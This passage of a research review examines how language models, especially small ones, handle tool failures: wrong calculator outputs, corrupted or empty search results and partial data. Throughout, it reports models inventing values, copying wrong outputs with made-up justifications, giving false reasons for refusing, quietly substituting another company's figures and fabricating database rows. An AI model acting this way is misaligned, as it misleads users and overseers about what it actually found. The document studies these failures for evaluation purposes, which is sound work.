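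Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, reached a similar conclusion using different tasks and six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe predicted whether a tool was needed with an AUROC of 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B and up to 0.96 for the larger models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Having the model reason about whether it needed a tool before acting could reduce accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because the model described the call it was going to make but never produced a valid one.

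### Calling a tool when none is needed

The same study found many unnecessary tool calls. When it wasn't told to limit its calls, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 of them on 750 easy tasks, such as naming the capital of France. These tasks are easy for most models, but one this small may have needed help with some of them.

Llama-3.1-8B's tool calls on ToolFailBench's control questions are harder to justify, because the prompt told the model to answer such questions directly. It scored 0% on them, but any tool call counts as a failure, so its explanations may still have been right. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the same model called the calculator for only 19% of the arithmetic problems. These results show that a call rate measured in one setup is a poor guide to the rate in another. The two studies used different tools, prompts and questions, so we can't tell which of these explains the difference.

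Some small models also do worse when they have a tool. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tested each model on school-level maths problems it had solved at least half the time without tools, this time letting it decide whether to use one. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 39.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 92.0% to 64.2%. Qwen2.5-7B lost about 5 points and Qwen3-8B less than 2. Because the researchers chose the problems by the models' scores without tools, chance could explain a small drop, but not Llama-3.2-3B's drop of 49 points.

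Zeng and colleagues think that models misjudge what they know. They point out that Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem where it was right more than 90% of the time without tools, and often made none where it was right less than 20% of the time. The probe results suggest instead that the model has information about what it knows, but that this has little effect on whether it calls a tool. Behaviour alone can't settle which explanation is correct. Zeng and colleagues also blame training that rewards only a correct final answer, because it doesn't penalise unnecessary calls.

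Earlier models also often gained little from tools. In *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)*, Jacovi (2024) reported more than 340 experiments with models such as Flan-PaLM and GPT-3, which learned to use tools only from examples in the prompt. On most question sets, they did no better with tools than without. Models are now usually trained to use tools, so that result mainly describes an earlier generation.

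With search, the main harm from unnecessary calls concerns questions that have no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, define over-searching as continuing to search after the point at which the model already has the correct outcome. For a question such as who will be US president in 2075, the correct outcome is to decline to answer. Their 1,188 questions are evenly split between answerable and unanswerable ones, and they include two small models:

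| Model | Correct on answerable questions, without → with search | Declined unanswerable questions, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.3% → 64.2% | 53.5% → 49.1% |
| Hermes3-3B | 35.0% → 54.2% | 60.8% → 27.5% |

Search helped both models a great deal on answerable questions, which fits the advice that small models should search. But Hermes3-3B declined fewer than half as many unanswerable questions with search as without it. Search results seldom state that something is unknown, so they give a model little reason to decline. Xie and colleagues measured excess searches directly only in six larger or hosted models, which made about 70% more searches than they needed on the questions they got right.

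A tool can affect a model's answer even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer from memory, with and without a related but unhelpful tool. The tool's presence reduced the share of questions answered from 98.2% to 63.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a hosted model, the share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. An experiment that breaks a tool therefore needs a comparison in which the same tool is present and working. Otherwise, researchers may attribute missing answers to the failure when the tool's presence alone caused them.

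## Do models notice that a tool has failed?

When a tool returns a wrong value with status "ok", the model can notice the failure only by comparing the value with something else. This is often possible with a calculator, because the model wrote the expression and can estimate the answer. Most experiments on whether models notice tool failures used larger or hosted models, so they provide only indirect evidence about small models.

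### Checking a calculator by estimation

To estimate 2% of 390,000, a model can round the population to 400,000, take 1% of that (4,000) and double it. The calculator should therefore return something near 8,000. The distance between a returned value r and an estimate e, in powers of ten, is:

d = |log₁₀(r / e)|

Suppose the model rejects any result that is more than double the estimate or less than half of it (a d above 0.3). If the calculator returns 78,000, d is 0.99 and the check catches the error. If it returns 7,300, d is only 0.04, and the check accepts a figure that is 500 people too low. A stricter limit would catch 7,300, but it would also reject correct results when the estimate is rougher.

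### A calculator that returns wrong answers

Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, tested whether models catch such errors. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. The numbers ranged from −20 to 20 in the easiest problems and from −1,000 to 1,000 in the hardest. Each prompt included the calculator's output, so the models didn't have to call the calculator.

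The researchers made the calculator give wrong answers in three ways. They replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign, so a correct answer of 25 might become 21, 205 or −25. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Command-R (35 billion parameters) and Command-R+ (104 billion). All five are now old, and none is known to be small. The table shows the percentage of problems the models answered correctly.

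| Model | Best score without a calculator | Working calculator | Broken calculator | Broken, with a warning | Broken, with a warning and step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85 | 99 | 23 | 53 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 98 | 76 | 82 | 89 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90 | 98 | 84 | 90 | 95 |
| Command-R+ | 77 | 94 | 57 | 76 | 84 |
| Command-R | 63 | 86 | 16 | 14 | 42 |

Every model did worse with the broken calculator than without a calculator. They tended to copy the wrong output and invent a justification for it instead of relying on their own arithmetic. The paper's text gives the largest drop as 47%, but its figures show a drop of about 63 percentage points for GPT-3.5.

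Part of that drop comes from the prompts. Without a calculator, four of the five models scored highest when the prompt included step-by-step reasoning and worked examples. When the broken-calculator prompt included both but still no warning, GPT-3.5 scored 87%, slightly more than it had without a calculator. Command-R scored only 11%, so the prompt doesn't explain its drop.

In the warning, the researchers told the model that "the tool can sometimes give incorrect answers" and asked it to verify the output. This helped four models but not Command-R, which improved only when they also asked for step-by-step reasoning. More elaborate warnings weren't consistently better. One added a confidence score, which the researchers computed by comparing the wrong output with the right answer, so a real calculator couldn't supply it.

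Sun and colleagues then gave the models the easier task of accepting or rejecting the calculator's output without solving the problem. Half of the 600 outputs were correct, so a model that accepted everything would score 50%. Without a warning, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 scored 92%, Command-R+ 83%, GPT-3.5 79% and Command-R 62%. To reach 79%, GPT-3.5 must have rejected at least about 58% of the wrong outputs, even if it accepted every correct one. Yet when it had to solve the problems with the broken calculator, it gave the right answer only 23% of the time. It could often recognise a wrong output when asked to check it, but it used that ability much less while answering a question. Warnings also led GPT-3.5 and Command-R to reject many correct outputs.

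Whether the models rejected a wrong output depended more on how many characters had changed than on how far the number was from the right answer, so they don't seem to check results by estimating them as a person would. For example, 78,000 adds one digit to 7,800 and 7,300 changes one, so both count as one-character errors, but an order-of-magnitude check would catch only 78,000.

The easiest error to catch also differed between models. It was a flipped sign for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5, an added or missing digit for GPT-3.5 and Command-R, and a wrong last digit for Command-R+. All five rejected far fewer wrong outputs when the right answer was above a million. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Command-R+ caught most errors even in problems they couldn't solve, while the weaker GPT-3.5 and Command-R missed more. Small models may accept even more wrong outputs, but Sun and colleagues list the lack of smaller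 open models as a limitation of their study.

An informal test of an older model, vgel.me's *GPT-3 will ignore tools when it disagrees with them*, shows how erratic these judgements can be. GPT-3 had to find the floor area of a room measuring 1,065 by 88,675 metres. The correct answer is 94,438,875 square metres. When the calculator returned 1, GPT-3 ignored it and made up an area of 9,521,875. It accepted 94,438,874, which is wrong by one, but it also accepted 2,882, which is about 33,000 times too small, and then rejected 1,441. When GPT-3 rejected a result, it gave the user an invented number without mentioning the faulty calculator.

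In another trial, the tool returned 17 as the tenth Fibonacci number. The right answer is 55, and GPT-3 had assigned a 99.65% probability to the tool returning 55, but it still answered 17. These are single conversations, so they only illustrate the problem, but they show that a model can have the right value available and still report the tool's wrong one.

### Error messages and plausible wrong values

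In longer tasks, a model often has no simple estimate to check a result against. Kraishan studied such tasks in simulated environments from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an established benchmark. The environments included file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and vehicle controls. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-Instruct and a reasoning version of each. The paper doesn't give their sizes.

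Each model attempted 24 tasks under five conditions, twice each, for 240 trials per model. The two Claude models repeated the whole set with an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920 trials. In each trial designed to include a fault, the software was set to inject one fault, once, at a chosen point. It could inject some faults only if the model called a particular tool. Kraishan excluded trials in which the fault never occurred, leaving 1,694.

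| Condition | What the model receives | Noticed a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | The normal result | 26.8% | 63.3% | +0.01 |
| Timeout | A timeout error | 91.6% | 59.6% | +0.53 |
| Missing tool | A message that the tool is unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% | +1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | A message that an argument is unknown | 91.2% | 59.2% | +1.85 |
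| Corrupted value | A wrong value in the right format | 58.8% | 60.4% | +0.56 |

To measure noticing, Kraishan had another language model read one tool call, its result and what the agent wrote next, then label whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge was not told whether there had been a fault. It agreed with a human coder in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both labelled. An agent that noticed a fault but wrote nothing about it counts as not having noticed.

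The models noticed a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three faults with an error message. They noticed these faults equally often, even though a timeout may only need another attempt while a missing tool requires a new plan. This suggests that the models were responding to the error message and not to how serious the failure was.

The corrupted values came without an error message. The software changed a number by 20% to 60%, removed an item from a list or replaced a field. The models noticed a problem in 58.8% of these trials. Timing doesn't explain why this rate differs from the rate for timeouts, because both failures typically occurred at the same step.

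Some of these errors would be hard for anyone to catch. A model can work out that something is wrong if a fuel gauge shows more fuel than the tank can hold, but there may be nothing in the transcript that contradicts a share price that is 20% too high. A detection rate below 100% therefore doesn't always mean that the model missed an error it could have caught. Across all four faults, the reasoning models noticed a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones. Telling the two Claude models to check every result didn't measurably help.

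The 26.8% is the false-alarm rate, the share of trials in which the model reported a problem although the call had succeeded. The other rates would be misleading without it, because a model that reported a problem after every call would flag 100% of faults without distinguishing them from successes. The reporting rate was 32.0 percentage points above the false-alarm rate for corrupted values and 64.5 points above it for faults with an error message.

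A simple calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives a rough idea of how often the models really noticed the corruption. Suppose they noticed a share n of the corrupted values, and complained about the rest as often as they complained about correct results. Then:

0.588 = n + (1 − n) × 0.268

This gives n = 0.44, so the models would have noticed about 44% of the corrupted values. The same calculation gives 88% for faults with an error message. These are only estimates, partly because the judge examined fault-free trials at their midpoint, while many faults occurred earlier.

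The simulated tools also produced real errors, such as a failed login or an insufficient balance. In fault-free trials where the judge examined one of these errors, the model had acknowledged it 90% of the time. Kraishan left these trials out of the false-alarm rate because reporting a real error is the right response.

### Why a task can end correctly with a wrong answer

Kraishan's test of recovery compares what the agent changed, such as files, bookings or orders, with what the same model changed in a fault-free run of the same task:

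A = matching fields / all fields in the fault-free run

A trial counts as recovered only if A = 1, meaning that every field matches the fault-free run. This comparison avoids blaming a fault for a task that the model couldn't do anyway. A recovered trial may still have failed the task, because the fault-free run may have failed too. Each trial had a limit of 15 tool calls, and 27% of all trials reached it.

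Two fault-free runs can end in different states because the models choose their words and actions partly at random. The end states matched in 63.3% of cases overall. The rate was 84.4% for the ordinary version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and 41.7% for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen3 reasoning model.

After a timeout, 59.6% of trials matched the fault-free run, less than four points below the rate for two runs with no fault at all. Most of the mismatches were therefore probably ordinary variation between runs, not damage from the timeout. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Kraishan argues that this is because the model can't bring the tool back by trying again, so it has to find another way to do the task.

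The other faults may still do some harm. The 95% confidence interval for the fault-free rate runs from 53.1% to 73.2%, so the study could easily miss a small effect. When Kraishan also accounted for differences between the models, the renamed parameter had a statistically significant effect.

The models often failed to notice the corrupted values, but these values hardly changed the end states. The software altered only the value that the model saw, not the environment. If the model merely reported the value, its answer would be wrong, but the files and bookings would be the same as in a correct run.

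Suppose a search gives Iceland's population as 290,000 instead of 390,000, and the model calculates 2% of that and tells the user 5,800. By Kraishan's measure the model has recovered, because neither the search nor the calculation changes anything outside the transcript. If the model had used the number to order 5,800 leaflets, the measure would detect the error, because the order would differ from the one in the fault-free run. A test of an agent that only searches and calculates therefore has to check the answer itself.

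People often find these errors before software does. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a production system in which people reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the silent failures. In one incident in that system, an agent mistook a stored error page for content and wrote a confident analysis based on it.

Noticing a fault didn't reliably lead to recovery either. Kraishan's models recovered in 55.6% of the trials in which they noticed a problem and 55.7% of those in which they didn't. This comparison is misleading because corrupted values were the hardest faults to notice but rarely affected the end state. Among trials with the same fault, models recovered more often when they noticed it. This link was weaker and no longer statistically significant when Kraishan also controlled for the model, possibly because some models are better at both noticing and recovering.

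### Obvious errors in ToolMaze

Models also miss wrong results that common sense should be enough to detect. In ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, a tool might return a negative price, the weather for Tokyo when the model asked about Beijing, or a total of ten items with a list of only two, all without signalling an error. The benchmark has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, and runs each task once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of failure.

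The recovery rate covers only runs where the model encountered the fault. To recover from a transient failure, the model must retry. After a persistent failure, it must take another route, or stop if there is none. The next table gives the average for nine models and the result for Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest whose size is known. The averages for unsignalled failures are derived from the gaps the paper reports.

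| Failure | Average recovery, nine models | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Signalled, transient | 81.4% | 80.2% |
| Unsignalled, transient | 27.7% | 16.6% |
| Signalled, persistent | 38.1% | 33.1% |
| Unsignalled, persistent | 17.6% | 11.5% |

On average, recovery was 37 percentage points lower when the failure came without an error message. The two rows for transient failures are the most useful comparison, because in both the model only has to repeat the call. The models often did so after an error message but rarely after an absurd result, so most of the difference probably comes from failing to notice the absurd result or to treat it as a sign of failure. The gap is smaller for persistent failures, partly because models often couldn't find another approach even when an error message reported the failure.

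These results come from a prompt that warned the models about tool failures and told them to consider whether each result made sense. Without that warning, models could do much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of the tasks when nothing went wrong, but only 5.8% when a tool had a temporary error that it did not signal.

ToolMaze and Kraishan's study measure different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict on how much damage a wrong value does. ToolMaze requires the model to respond to the fault, for example by calling the tool again, and models recovered from only 27.7% of unsignalled transient failures. In Kraishan's study, 60.4% of the trials with a corrupted value ended in the same state as a fault-free run, but a model can overlook the fault and still count as having recovered.

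A low recovery rate in ToolMaze doesn't by itself show that a model failed to notice the errors. In one published trace, a model recognised that the data was corrupted but called the next tool when it should have stopped.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested what happens when software detects the error for the model. They used 80 of the harder ToolMaze tasks with unsignalled failures, and four hosted models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.7 Max. On average, the models completed 10.9% of the tasks. This rose to 28.1% when a program checked each result and, if it found a problem, added a note describing it and listing tools the model could use to recover. In separate tests, a note without the list of tools brought no measurable improvement. Those models needed help choosing the next step as well as noticing the error, so failing to notice errors may not fully explain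 the low recovery rates in ToolMaze.

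## What do models say when a search returns nothing?

An empty result is easier to detect than a wrong one because it doesn't have to be checked against an estimate or a second source. The right response depends on whether the model could answer without the tool. It may be able to give a public fact such as Iceland's population from its training data, but it could only make up a customer's bank balance or this morning's temperature in Reykjavik.

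When a question concerns a private record, a judge can identify a fabrication from the transcript alone. When it concerns a public fact, an answer like "about 390,000" after an empty search could come from accurate knowledge, outdated knowledge or a lucky guess. Researchers would also have to test what the model can recall without a tool to tell which, so it is much simpler to ask for values that exist only inside the test.

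### Values that only the tool can supply

Sethi and colleagues took this approach with 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, such as a bank, a stock inventory and a store of medical results. Each question asks for one exact value, for example a patient's latest haemoglobin result. The model must call its only tool, which returns one of eight kinds of unusable response. Each kind occurs eight times in every system. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a hosted model of unknown size.

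A larger Gemini model labelled the responses according to whether each one gives a value (A), warns that the value may be unreliable (W), declines to give a value (R) and, if it declines, gives a reason that the payload supports (E). The examples below assume that the tool returned `#Zx!!` instead of an account balance.

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | R = 1, A = 0, E = 1 | "The bank's system sent back unreadable text, so I don't have the balance." |
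| Unfaithful refusal | R = 1, A = 0, E = 0 | "I'm not allowed to look up balances." |
| Hedged answer | A = 1, W = 1 | "The balance is listed as #Zx!!, but the record may be damaged." |
| Fabrication | A = 1, W = 0 | "The balance is $2,950.10." |

The fabrication label covers more than invented numbers. A model also receives it for repeating `#Zx!!` as if that were the balance, or for reading missing data as zero or "none". The researchers add fabrications (F) and unfaithful refusals (U) to get what they call the dishonest rate:

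dishonest rate = (N(F) + N(U)) / N

They calculate it for 688 of the questions. The other 336 ask for something that the tool's description doesn't offer, so a refusal for that reason would be accurate. A person who checked ten of the judge's "unfaithful refusal" labels on such questions agreed with none of them. Removing the 336 questions leaves 86 for each kind of failure.

The next table gives the dishonest rate under two prompts. The deployment prompt tells the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns, and the neutral prompt leaves that instruction out.

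| What the tool returned | Deployment prompt | Neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| A response without the necessary field | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| An empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| A response that breaks off before the value | 3.5% | 8.1% |
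| A server error (signalled) | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| A timeout (signalled) | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| All failures | 14.1% | 10.2% |

After an empty result, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually reported the failure honestly. Its 8.1% rate of dishonest responses is seven out of 86, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 16%. The two prompts differed by only two responses. The result for signalled errors is firmer. Under the deployment prompt, none of the 172 responses to a server error or timeout was dishonest, so a true rate above about 2% is unlikely.

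Redacted and unreadable values account for 59 of the 97 dishonest responses under the deployment prompt. Sethi and colleagues point out that in both cases something fills the field where the answer should be. The model then has something to report, whereas an empty result or a cut-off response leaves a visible gap.

The harm these responses would do is less clear, because the published rates count invented values together with repeated placeholders. A user can see that "the balance is [REDACTED]" gives no figure, but can't tell that "$2,950.10" is invented. An empty result leaves little to repeat, so a fabrication there is probably either an invented value or a claim that the value is zero or doesn't exist, and both can mislead. The high rate for redacted values may therefore overstate how much worse they are for users than empty results.

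When the model didn't report the failure, it nearly always stated a value without qualification. The judge found only one hedged answer in 5,111 responses from several parts of the study. Unfaithful refusals were also rare in the main test, making up one of the 97 dishonest responses under the deployment prompt.

Prompts in common use may produce higher rates. Sethi and colleagues examined nine frameworks for building agents and found that none of the prompts supplied with them included instructions for when a tool fails. The dishonest rate was 24.7% under CrewAI's prompt, which has the strongest wording requiring a final answer. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 14.1% because it comes from a different procedure and a different selection of questions.

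The study has two weaknesses as evidence about small models. The researchers checked the judge against only 30 responses labelled by one person, although the judge and that person agreed on 94.4% of those that counted towards the main results. Also, no model in the study is known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters, including the three on which the researchers repeated parts of the test (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B).

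### Partial results in longer tasks

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studies tasks in which a model can build on a bad result or find the value somewhere else, which a single lookup gives it little opportunity to do. The test environment, RetryRealistic, has eight tools. Four handle files and folders, and the others run shell commands, query a database, send requests to a local web server and do arithmetic. The files, databases and access permissions are real, so a model that tries to open a file without permission gets the operating system's own error. There is no search engine, and the nearest equivalent to an empty search is a database query that returns no rows.

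Each of the 30 tasks has an answer that software can check and more than one way to reach it. The minimum number of tool calls ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. The researchers ran Llama-3.1-8B, the only small model, along with Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model attempted each task three times with every fault that applied to it, for a total of 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

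A separate model compared each final answer with the correct one. It counted an answer as fabricated if the answer asserted a wrong or unsupported value. This definition is broader than this report's because it includes ordinary calculation mistakes. Differences in the fabrication rate between faults are therefore more informative than any single rate.

| Fault | If the model repeats the call | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
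|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Always fails | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Always fails | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Failed shell command | Always fails | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
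| Not found | Always fails | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data led to more than twice as many fabrications as any other fault. In one run, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them correctly but reported the result, $32,000, as the total "across all rows". The correct total was $48,750.

The 38.3% rate probably understates the danger. Kaynar and colleagues calculate it from all 307 runs in which the fault was triggered, including 84 in which it changed nothing, for example because the call returned a single row that the software couldn't shorten.

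### Changing only the payload

The faults in the table differ in several ways, including which tool they affect and whether they clear up when the model tries again. To isolate the effect of the content, Kaynar and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the same call failed at the same point and only the payload changed. They used 27 of the tasks, with 324 runs for each payload.

| Payload | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
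|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message that the data is unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

An empty result led to far fewer fabrications than partial data. Similarly, Gemini 2.5 Flash was much more likely to mislead the user when the payload contained something that looked like an answer. An empty result led to only slightly more fabrications than an explicit message (about 64 runs compared with 52), a difference small enough to be chance.

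The share of honest failures barely changed between the three payloads, so a clear message didn't make the agents report failure more often. When agents got a clear message instead of partial data, about 19% of runs shifted from a wrong answer to a correct one, presumably because agents without usable data took the other route to the answer. The many honest failures after a denied permission in the main experiment probably have a different cause. Those tasks were nearly impossible to rescue, so an honest failure was usually the best outcome left.

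### Silent ingestion and its limits

Kaynar and colleagues explain the effect of partial data as "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on it. The alternative explanation is that agents fabricate only after retrying repeatedly, when they are running out of steps.

When the agent repeated a visibly failing call at most once, 20.7% of runs ended in a fabrication, compared with 7.0% when it did so three times or more. This comparison is weaker than it looks because partial results, the most dangerous fault, never count as visibly failing calls, so nearly all runs with that fault fall into the first group. Among runs with a denied permission or a missing login, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

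In 554 of the 609 runs affected by partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the affected call at most once. Of those 554 runs, 27.8% ended in a fabrication, and most ended in a correct answer or an honest failure. These figures are evidence against the idea that agents fabricate after a long struggle. They don't show that the agents overlooked the problem, since an agent that notices missing rows may sensibly try another source instead of repeating the call.

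A third test removed the reasoning that the agents wrote before each action. The share of correct answers stayed almost the same, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall and from 38% to 52% when a tool returned partial data. Written reasoning gives an agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete, which would explain the increase after partial data. Reasoning must also help in other ways, because fabrications rose for every fault, including those with a clear error message.

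The payload experiment is the best evidence for silent ingestion, but it hardly applies to the small model. Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data (about 30 of 81) and in 33% of runs with an explicit message that the data was unavailable (about 27 of 81). DeepSeek-V4's rates were 25% and 0%. Most of the small model's wrong answers therefore need another explanation, such as errors later in the task or a tendency to produce a figure whatever the tool returns.

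This also limits how far the 0% fabrication rate for signalled errors in Sethi and colleagues' study applies to small models. Their question ends after one lookup, so a model that reads the error has nothing left to do except report it. In RetryRealistic, the agent still has a task to finish and other tools to try, and even explicit errors led to fabrications in 6% to 15% of runs across the four models.

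### When "nothing" is a valid answer

Sometimes an empty result answers the question. If a complete database contains no orders from a company, the company has placed zero orders. But if the database contains no row for a bank account, the account's balance is unknown. The tool may return the same result in both cases, so the model has to work out from the question what the absence means.

One test in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) depends on this distinction. The agent had to answer six questions from a database of customers and orders and write the answers to a file. Some questions named a company that wasn't in the database, for which the expected answer was 0. Roig read 900 transcripts by hand, 30 for each model in each of ten scenarios. None of the three models was small. They were Granite 4 Small (32 billion parameters), Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and DeepSeek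 V3.1 (671 billion).

Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes searched for the company, found that it was missing and used figures from a company with a similar name. In the Iceland example, this would mean reporting Ireland's population. In other cases the model dropped the company from the query and reported a figure for all companies combined. The models often mentioned the swap in their reasoning, but the file contained only the requested values, so a program reading it would have received a real figure for the wrong company with no sign of the change.

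Substituting an entity in this way is harder to detect than inventing a number, because the value comes from the tool. A check that only looks for the reported figure in the transcript would find it. In a published *ReAct* trace, a model made a similar swap after an empty search, giving the date of a film instead of a board game, although it took that date from memory.

Roig suspects that training models to be helpful encourages them to offer a substitute, but he didn't test this. He also doesn't report how often they did so. The two models failed 33 of their 60 runs in this scenario, but for several reasons, and Llama 4 Maverick's most common mistake was to guess how the database spelled a value. Roig doesn't report substitutions for Granite 4 Small, the smallest of the three models, so his study is no evidence that small models are especially prone to them.

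An explicit rule for missing companies seems to help. DeepSeek V3.1's success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5% in an easier version of the test, which added an instruction to assume 0 if a company wasn't in the database. This version also added an instruction to examine the database's structure first, so the rule wasn't the only change. Roig reports that the rule nearly eliminated the confusion over missing companies.

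An answer of zero can be wrong if the query was faulty. Granite 4 Small sometimes filtered for a region code it had guessed, such as "SW", got no matches and reported 0 without checking whether the code existed. DeepSeek V3.1 often listed the codes in the database before filtering. The same precaution works for an ordinary search. If "population of Iceland" returns nothing, trying a query that should succeed, such as "Iceland", helps show whether the information is missing or the search is broken.

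In some of Roig's transcripts, models also invented data after a tool failed. When Llama 4 Maverick couldn't get its code to work, it proposed a "hypothetical example" with 100 customers and an average age of 35.5, and wrote those numbers to the file as its answer. Granite 4 Small tried to open text files with a database tool. In some runs it then created its own tables, filled them with made-up rows and answered from those. Its queries of those tables worked, so the transcripts contained real tool results about invented data.

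### What a small model has to fall back on

For public facts, a model can legitimately answer from memory instead of reporting failure, if the answer is labelled as coming from memory. Neither of the two fault-injection experiments measures how often models do this or how often those answers are right, because the values in their tests come from files, databases and fictional records.

Research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds documents and adds them to the prompt, comes closer. Sethi and colleagues mention two benchmarks. RGB tests whether models decline to answer when the documents are irrelevant, and FaithEval found that models give unsupported answers when the text contains no evidence. In both, the model receives text it can mistake for evidence. After an empty search, the model has only the question and its memory, so rates from those benchmarks may not apply.

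How good that memory is depends strongly on the size of the model. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models without any tools on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall when someone asks. A model answers each question q eight times, and its grade is the share of correct answers among those that are clearly right or wrong:

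g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

To find out whether a model has stored a fact, the researchers show it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear. The model must either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. The fact counts as stored if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of these two tasks. For the fact to count as known, g(q) must be above 0.5 on all four questions in a harder test without the passage. Two questions ask about the fact in one direction (who was the bassist who helped form this band?) and two in the other (which band did this bassist help form?).

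The four Gemma 3 models show the effect of size within one family:

| Model | Not stored | Known without step-by-step reasoning | Known with or without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 10.5% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B (larger) | 35.3% | 23.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B (larger) | 23.1% | 36.8% | 45.8% |

The 1-billion-parameter model had stored about one fact in seven, and the 27-billion-parameter model about three in four. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemma 3 4B could recall only about a quarter of the facts it had stored, and the 27B model about half. When a search fails, a small model is therefore less likely than a larger one to have stored the fact, and less likely to recall it if it has.

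These percentages understate how often a model could answer an ordinary question, because a user asks in only one direction. Models are also more reliable on popular facts than on obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues measured a fact's popularity by visits to its Wikipedia page, and found a much larger gap in storage between popular and rare facts in Gemma 3 4B than in the strongest models. A small model may well have stored the capital of Iceland but nothing reliable about a minor Icelandic band. Their benchmark leaves out facts that change over time, such as a city's population, for which even a well-stored value can be out of date.

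Asking a small model to reason step by step about what it remembers is only a partial remedy. When the Gemma models from 4B upwards did this, they were more likely to give the right answer at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to give it nearly every time. A user normally sees one attempt and can't tell whether the model would repeat the answer.

The grades also leave out responses with no attempted answer, so they don't show whether a small model would tell the user that it can't answer. This matters a great deal after an empty search, because poor recall does no harm if the model discloses it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues is another reason for caution, because Qwen3-1.7B lost accuracy even when it relied on memory only for the queries it seemed most likely to get right.

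## When is giving up an unhelpful refusal?

A model with neither a tool result nor a reliable memory should tell the user so. But it can also stop too early, or give a false reason for stopping. Suppose a user asks for Iceland's population and the first search returns an empty list. The model could decline in three ways:

| Reply | Is the reason true? | What the user is likely to do next |
|---|---|---|
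| "My search returned no results, so I don't have a figure." | Yes | Try another source, or ask for an estimate |
| "Sorry, I can't help with that." | It gives none | Guess what went wrong |
| "My search tool doesn't cover population data." | No | Stop asking, or look for a different tool |

The first reply is an honest report, the second is an unhelpful refusal, and the third is an unfaithful refusal. The third is the most harmful because it discourages the user from repeating a search that might work a minute later.

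A refusal can be honest about its reason and still be unhelpful if the model could have served the user by trying another query or giving a labelled estimate.

### How sure does a model have to be?

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 to the user, a refusal is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model is right with probability p, the expected value of answering is p − (1 − p)c. Answering is better than refusing when this is above zero, which means:

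p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure.

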